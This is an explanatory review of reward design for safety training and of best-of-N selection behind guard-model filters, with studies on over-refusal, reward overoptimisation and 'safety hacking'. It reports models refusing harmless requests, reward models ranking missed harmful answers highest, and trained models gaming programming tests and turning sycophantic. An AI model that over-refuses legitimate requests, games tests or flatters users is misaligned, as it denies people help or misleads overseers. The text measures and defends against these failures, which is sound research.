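This error could affect the guard-only model's safety rate the most, because nearly all its answers were refusals. Most of these refusals were probably genuine, and Qwen3-235B also rated 99.7% of the answers safe. The hybrid reward offers some protection, since the guard will often classify an answer with refusal language as a refusal, which caps the answer's reward at −5.

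### Adding harmless prompts

Qwen's hybrid reward discourages refusals on harmful prompts, where refusing is often reasonable. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had already tried a different approach in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. Their method, TARS, adds harmless prompts to the training data and rewards helpfulness only on those.

They trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to reason before answering. On harmful prompts, the reward came from OpenAI's moderation service, which gives a harm score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories:

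- 1 if the highest harm score is below 0.1
- 1 − the highest harm score otherwise

On harmless prompts, including ambiguous ones that sound dangerous but aren't, the reward was a general preference model's score for the answer, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Answers that didn't separate the reasoning from the final response received no reward.

In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the answers became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless and ambiguous requests too. These refusals are more direct evidence of over-refusal than Qwen's refusal rate. They also show that the problem isn't specific to Qwen3Guard, since the reward came from another organisation's classifier.

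Kim and colleagues then varied the share of harmful prompts in a 2,000-prompt training set from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. This trade-off arises because the model confuses some harmful and harmless requests, and what it learns on one kind carries over to the other. This would explain why adding ambiguous prompts reduced refusals without making the model less safe. The reward itself doesn't force the trade-off, because GRPO compares answers only within a prompt. A model that could always tell the two kinds of request apart could earn the full safety reward on harmful requests and still help with harmless ones.

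For the evaluation, Kim and colleagues used the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and an automated evaluator called StrongReject to identify refusals. Neither had supplied the reward. At a given level of safety, TARS refused fewer harmless requests than models trained to imitate written reasoning or models trained with the same rewards but without reasoning.

Unlike the hybrid reward, TARS doesn't give the model an incentive to be as helpful as possible on harmful prompts, although an undetected harmful response still scores as high as a refusal. It is unclear how much this difference matters in practice. When Kim and colleagues replaced the safety reward on harmful prompts with the general preference score, the trade-off between safety and refusals was about the same, though the model couldn't be pushed as far towards safety.

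### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

Qwen's rewards penalise unsafe thinking even if the final answer is safe. Kim and Kumar (2026) do the opposite in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, arguing that a model has to consider the harmful reading of a request before it can tell whether the request is really harmful.

Their starting point was a test of four open models on 1,000 harmful prompts. The models' reasoning usually stayed safe from beginning to end, and when it didn't, the answer tended to be harmful as well. Kim and Kumar wanted a model that could reason about harm and then return to a safe answer. They used OpenAI's moderation service to calculate two rewards for harmful prompts:

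reasoning reward = the reasoning's highest harm score, up to a maximum of 0.3

answer reward = 1 − the answer's highest harm score

When Kim and Kumar added the two together and applied the sum to the whole output, answers became safe early in training, but the reasoning became more and more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made those answers less helpful. Kim and Kumar then stopped training on outputs whose answers were already as safe as possible, and the reasoning became less harmful.

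The final method, SEAR, applies the reasoning reward only to the reasoning tokens and the answer reward only to the answer tokens, with a separate advantage for each part. With this change, the reasoning became more harmful up to a point, while the answers stayed safe. Harmless prompts have a separate helpfulness reward, as in TARS.

SEAR reached a combined safety and compliance score of 0.930. Training on the answer's safety alone reached 0.892, and a TARS model with over four times as many parameters reached 0.909. Kim and Kumar averaged the parameters of four training runs for both SEAR and the versions with simpler rewards to make the comparison fairer.

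The combined score is a poor measure of balance, though. It is a quadratic mean:

score = √[(safety² + compliance²) / 2]

Because the score is a quadratic mean of safety and compliance, a model that refused every request would still score 0.71, with a safety of 1 and a compliance of 0. For the same average, the score is also higher when the two values are unequal. For example, 1.00 and 0.86 give 0.933, while 0.93 and 0.93 give 0.930. A lead of 0.02 could therefore come from a less balanced model.

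Another test checked whether the model could recover after a different model wrote a harmful start to its reasoning. On one set of prompts, SEAR's answers had an average safety score of 0.901, versus 0.869 for the version trained on answer safety alone. The moderation service that supplied the training reward also produced these scores, a weakness that ShieldDiff's evaluation shared.

SEAR also depends on nobody misusing the reasoning. Developers can hide it in a product they control, but anyone who runs an open model can read it. The limit of 0.3 reduces this risk only as far as the classifier's scores are accurate.

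### Beam's trade between refusal and compliance

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training on a far larger scale, for an open model with 501 billion parameters. The AI company first trained a "teacher" model for safety and general behaviour, then trained Beam to imitate both this teacher and another that specialised in difficult tasks.

During the safety teacher's reinforcement learning, a language model judged whether each response answered the request, refused it, or pivoted to helping with something else, such as preventing the harm. Only answers passed on harmless prompts, while either refusals or pivots passed on harmful ones. There were five harmful prompts for every harmless one.

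The teacher became better at refusing harmful requests and worse at complying with harmless ones. Imitation then reversed much of both changes.

| Relative change | Refusing or pivoting on harmful requests | Complying with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +8.3% | −10.5% |
| Imitation of both teachers | −4.4% | +9.9% |
| Both stages (calculated) | +3.5% | −1.6% |

The last row is based on the assumption that each change is relative to the previous stage. Reflection showed the same pattern in several rounds of training. The other teacher may have pulled Beam back towards answering, but the report doesn't test this explanation.

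In early experiments, increasing the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and method, also reduced over-refusal by 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. This fits the idea that models over-refuse partly because they fail to tell harmful and harmless requests apart.

In Reflection's own safety tests, the finished model refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. It complied with 87.7% of clearly harmless requests but only 70.8% of legitimate requests in a grey area. On 100,000 ordinary user prompts, Beam refused 2.3% and pivoted on 1.1%, about as often as other open models. As with Qwen's guard-only model, a problem that mainly affects people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects would barely change an average over everyday requests.

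The tests score responses much as the training reward does, so they can't reveal flaws in that scoring. For example, a response to a harmful request fails if it attempts the task at all, even if it leaves out everything dangerous. Qwen's reworked thriller answer would probably fail under this rule, although Qwen presents it as a success. To check the judge, Reflection had three people label each of 600 responses, and the judge matched the majority label 91.5% of the time. But they labelled whether a response answered, refused or pivoted, so the agreement doesn't establish how much harmful content Beam still produces.

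## Choosing the best of many answers behind a safety filter

Developers can also use a guard model without training the generator against it. In best-of-N sampling, the generator writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and a program returns the one with the highest score. Such systems often first discard every answer that a guard model flags, then rank the rest. The generator's parameters don't change, so it can't learn a classifier's mistakes as the image generators and Qwen3-4B could. But a larger N also makes the program more likely to find an answer that both the guard model and the reward model misjudge.

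### How overoptimisation grows with the number of answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer the gold model scored higher. Finally, they optimised for a proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

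They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln(n) − (n − 1) / n

To see why, let u be the share of the generator's answers that rank below a given answer. Choosing the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of this factor's logarithm over the chosen answers.

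Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. Both depend on the proxy model. The table applies the best-of-n formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. An average answer has a gold score of 0, and an answer one standard deviation better has a score of 1.

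| Answers per prompt, n | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α / (2β), which is 2 in this example. Beyond that point the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers.

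Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score than the sponge and a much lower gold score. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

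Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although this may depend on the training settings.

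### What later work confirmed and changed

These experiments used GPT-3 models, and their coefficients are now out of date, but the shape of the curves has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

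The 2022 study had no clear rule for how much the amount of training data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable improvement grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation brings no improvement, because the proxy contains too little information about which answers are better. Developers should therefore allow more optimisation only as they collect more data, and the returns from extra data diminish quickly. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √ln M, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

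Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic formulas fit that proxy almost equally well. With larger proxies and noise-free labels, √ln M fitted significantly better.

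Both studies used a gold model as the truth, so they can't detect errors that the gold model shares with people or with the proxy. They also used only one proxy, which ranked all the answers. A system with a safety filter has two proxies, the ranker and the filter, and their errors can combine.

### How a filter and a reward model fail together

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a simple system that draws N answers, drops those that a safety filter rejects and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. If the filter rejects all of them, the system returns nothing. They call it "safety hacking" when the system returns a harmful answer that the filter missed.

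The failure has two parts, contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of passing answers that are harmful. If 39% of a generator's answers are safe and pass the filter, and 1% are harmful and pass, contamination is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Picking a passing answer at random would therefore return a harmful one 2.5% of the time, no matter how many answers were drawn. Amplification is the increase above this rate that comes from ranking the answers by reward.

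Amplification depends on which kind of answer reaches the highest rewards. For any reward level t, let:

- s be the chance that a single draw is a safe answer that passes the filter and has a reward above t
- h be the chance that a single draw is a missed harm with a reward above t

The chance that the system returns a missed harm is then at least:

(1 − s)ᴺ − (1 − s − h)ᴺ

This is the probability that the N answers include at least one missed harm above t but no safe passing answer above t. In that case a missed harm must win. The chance is also at most:

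1 − (1 − h)ᴺ + (1 − s − h)ᴺ

The upper bound comes from the opposite case, where a safe passing answer scores above t and no missed harm does. A missed harm can't be selected in that case, so the bound is 1 minus the case's probability. Both bounds hold for every t, so t can be chosen separately to make each as tight as possible.

Suppose that 1% of draws are missed harms that outscore every possible safe answer. If t is the highest reward of any safe answer, then s = 0 and h = 0.01, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.99ᴺ. That is 1% for N = 1, about 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. Even with a filter that had 90% recall, missed harms would make up 1% of draws if 10% of the generator's answers were harmful.

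The result can hold even when some safe answers score higher than missed harms. If one draw in 1,000 were a safe answer scoring above t and one in 100 were a missed harm scoring above t, the system would return a missed harm at least 57% of the time at N = 100.

### Why a small average error doesn't protect

An average error weights each answer by how often the generator produces it. Best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring answer, which may be so rare that it barely affects that average.

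Wachi and colleagues prove this with a generator that has only two possible answers, a safe one and a harmful one that it produces with a small probability ε. The filter and the reward model both score the safe answer correctly, but the filter scores the harmful one just high enough to pass, and the reward model slightly overrates it. Both models' root-mean-square errors are proportional to √ε, so they shrink towards zero as the harmful answer becomes rarer. Yet the system returns the harmful answer whenever it appears among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. If ε is 0.01%, about 30,000 draws give a 95% chance of a harmful result. The size of the reward model's error makes no difference as long as the harmful answer scores higher than the safe one.

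A simulation shows the same effect with less extreme assumptions. Safe answers that pass the filter make up 39% of draws, harmful answers that the filter misses make up 1%, and correctly rejected answers make up 60%. The true reward is 0.8 for the safe answers and 0.2 for the missed harmful ones. The reward model adds random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe answers and 1.0 for the missed harmful ones. As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the share of selected answers that were harmful rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

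Two changes to the simulation confirm the cause. When both kinds of answer had a standard deviation of 0.2, harmful results disappeared by N = 32, because the safe answers' higher true reward decided the ranking. When missed harms had a standard deviation of 0.6, 69.7% of results were harmful at N = 8,192. So a large N makes the system safer if safe answers reliably score higher, and is dangerous only if the reward model sometimes greatly overrates missed harms.

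### Llama Guard 3 with two reward models

Wachi and colleagues then tested a real system. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests, including HarmBench. Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model with 8 billion parameters, estimated the probability that each answer was unsafe, and only answers with a probability of at most 5% passed the filter. A reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed.

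HarmBench's own classifier determined which of the passing answers were harmful. The table divides the harmful results into two kinds. In the first, every answer that passed the filter was harmful, so the ranking made no difference. In the second, a safe answer also passed, but a harmful one scored higher. The percentages exclude cases in which no answer passed, and rounding affects the totals.

| Share of returned answers | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
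|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no safe answer had passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Harmful, outscored a safe answer | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| All harmful answers | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

With Beaver as the reward model, drawing more answers nearly always produced a safe one, but Beaver often scored a harmful one higher. When Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with Skywork, the trend reversed, and choosing among 256 answers was safer than taking the first that passed the filter. The answers, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels were the same for both models, so only the ranking can explain the difference.

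Developers therefore can't predict from a guard model's recall how safe a system will be once a reward model chooses among the answers. They have to test the whole system at the N they intend to use. Skywork's good result applies only up to N = 256, since a few harmful answers that the guard misses could still have extremely high rewards and dominate a larger search.

Wachi and colleagues don't explain why the reward models differ. Beaver may put more weight on doing what the user asked, which would favour answers that comply with harmful prompts. Qwen's hybrid reward had a similar weakness, since a harmful answer that the guard failed to flag could receive the highest reward.

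With ShieldGemma as the filter and Beaver as the reward model, the share of returned answers that were harmful rose from 12.1% at N = 1 to 14.8% at N = 256. This rise of about 2.7 points is smaller than the one with Llama Guard, and chance could explain part of it, since the standard errors of the two rates were about 1.0 and 1.3 points. But ShieldGemma rejected the only answer for 14.2% of prompts at N = 1, and it rejected all 256 answers for only 1.3%. Drawing more answers therefore also led the system to respond to more harmful requests, and the share of all prompts that received a harmful answer rose from roughly 10% to 15%.

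All these rates depend on HarmBench's classifier, which is a language model that makes errors, and Wachi and colleagues report no human labels. If it raised a false alarm on 3% of harmless answers, nearly a third of the 9.1% of answers flagged at N = 1 would be harmless. Harms that both HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard miss don't appear in the figures. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, gives some support to the result with Beaver. It scored the answers for safety and usefulness together, and its scores fell as N grew while Beaver's rose.

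### A test with known errors

Experiments with simulated robots avoid the problem of an uncertain judge, because a simulator can determine exactly whether a movement breaks a safety rule. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. The model proposed N short movements for each decision. A second simulation predicted their results, and a program chose the movement with the best combined score for safety and progress. Khattar and colleagues added known errors to this second simulation, such as shifting the predicted positions of objects, typically by 10 centimetres along each axis.

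They also applied the filter-then-rank rule to saved decisions with these position errors. The rule discarded every movement predicted to be unsafe and chose the remaining one with the most progress. It chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75. A small part of this rise may come from situations in which none of the first five movements looked safe, since the count at N = 5 left those out.

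Choosing among more movements still helped slightly on average. The table covers 60 tasks, with the combined score and all three kinds of prediction error pooled.

| | Finished the task safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| One movement, no choice | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, with prediction errors | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, with perfect predictions | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Prediction errors eliminated about four-fifths of the possible reduction in safety violations. On some tasks, choosing among more candidates increased violations, which the average doesn't show. When the robot had to place a banana and the simulation underestimated how strongly the arm would respond, violations rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50. But Khattar and colleagues chose that task because it showed the effect clearly, and each figure comes from only ten attempts.

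### Choosing less aggressively

One remedy is to stop always taking the top answer. Wachi and colleagues test a method that draws one of the passing answers at random, with higher rewards making an answer more likely. Each answer's weight is:

weight = the larger of 0 and (reward − λ) / β

The program first limits the rewards to a fixed range, R, and then sets λ so that the weights average 1. Here β controls the strength of selection and is unrelated to the β in the overoptimisation formulas. A large β makes the choice nearly random, and a small one makes it nearly the same as best-of-N.

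If contamination is κ, the chance of returning a missed harm is at most:

κ + √[(R / β) × κ × (1 − κ)]

N doesn't appear in this formula, so drawing more answers can't push the risk above the limit. With the simulation's values (κ = 2.5%, R = 4 and β = 1), the limit is about 34%. The actual rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. Reducing β to 0.02 raised the actual rate to 15.2% at N = 8,192.

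The method can't remove contamination, and it also makes less use of a good reward model. With the Skywork reward model and 256 answers, it returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. Skywork tended to rank safe answers highest, so choosing less aggressively discarded useful information. Developers can only tell whether their own reward model does the same by labelling high-scoring answers with a judge other than the filter.

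Khattar and colleagues found modest benefits from a similar method. When the simulation underestimated the arm's response, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With errors in object positions, safe completion rose by only 1.3 points. The best setting differed for each kind of error, and developers wouldn't know it in advance.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers uncertain reward estimates instead of changing the selection rule. This targets overrated answers more directly. But if a harmful answer that the filter missed resembles the reward model's training data, its score may have low uncertainty, and the method would not lower it.

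### Better filters and several classifiers

A better filter reduces contamination directly. In the 1% example, raising the filter's recall from 90% to 99% would reduce missed harmful answers to 0.1% of draws. The chance of a harmful result at N = 100 would fall from 63% to about 10%. At N = 500 it would still be 39%, because the search is larger and any harmful answer the filter misses still outscores every safe one. If developers cut the filter's misses tenfold and then draw ten times as many answers, the risk returns to about its original level.

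They could also make the filter stricter, but it would then raise more false alarms, and more prompts would have no answer that passes. In Wachi and colleagues' test, Llama Guard's threshold was already strict, yet 9.1% of single answers that passed still counted as harmful.

Another option is to return only answers that several classifiers pass, which helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. Research on reward models shows how much this depends on their pretraining. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used one reward model to choose the best of up to 64 summaries and scored the chosen summary with other reward models. With the smallest models, the first model's score for its chosen summary was 1.39 points higher when it chose from 64 summaries than when it had only one. Scores from models built from the same pretrained model rose 94% as much, while scores from models with different pretraining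 rose 80% as much. Models with shared pretraining apparently scored many of the same summaries too high.

The paper concludes that combining several reward models in an ensemble reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Safety classifiers may behave differently, especially if each one can veto an answer instead of contributing to an average score. But two guard models built from the same language model, or trained on the same labels, are likely to miss some of the same harms.

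### Updating the classifier

If a fixed classifier's errors are the problem, developers can keep correcting them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh labels. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and retrain the proxy for each one, the gold score increases by:

β × d × ln(k)

Going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which was not tested. Retraining does not change the effect of random errors in the proxy.

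In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a second classifier, the auditor, to recognise answers that exploit a reward model. They first train a "Hacker" model to earn high rewards without being detected by the auditor. Whenever the Hacker succeeds too often, they update the auditor on the Hacker's latest answers and on older ones that the auditor still misses. The auditor takes as input the reward model's internal activations, which contain more information than the final score.

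They then train the real model with a modified reward:

reward × (auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

With γ = 2, an answer the auditor rates 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, while one rated 20% likely keeps 4%.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, and gaming is how often it cheated on programming tests, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the code.

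| | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| With a stronger defence against drift (KL penalty) | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| Several reward models, averaged | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained once on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

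Averaging several reward models removed about half of the added sycophancy and less than a third of the added gaming, and it made the model less helpful. A single retraining of the reward model worked better. The auditor worked best, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

Beigi and colleagues update the auditor only while training it against the Hacker, and keep it fixed while they train the real model. They argue that an auditor trained against a determined adversary can withstand ordinary training, and their results support this for the three kinds of exploitation they tested. Exploits that the Hacker never found could still get past the auditor. Auditors trained on sycophancy or on long-winded answers were barely better than chance at recognising gaming, so an auditor for harmful content would probably need its own training examples. None of these studies tested an auditor on harmful content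 or behind a best-of-N filter.

Updating a filter should be easier in best-of-N sampling than during training, because the generator doesn't adapt to the new version. Developers could have people label the answers that the system returns and retrain the filter on them. These answers include the harmful ones that the filter missed and the reward model ranked highest. After the update, the system would sometimes return other harmful answers that the filter still misses, so developers would need to label the newly returned answers before they could tell how much the update had helped.
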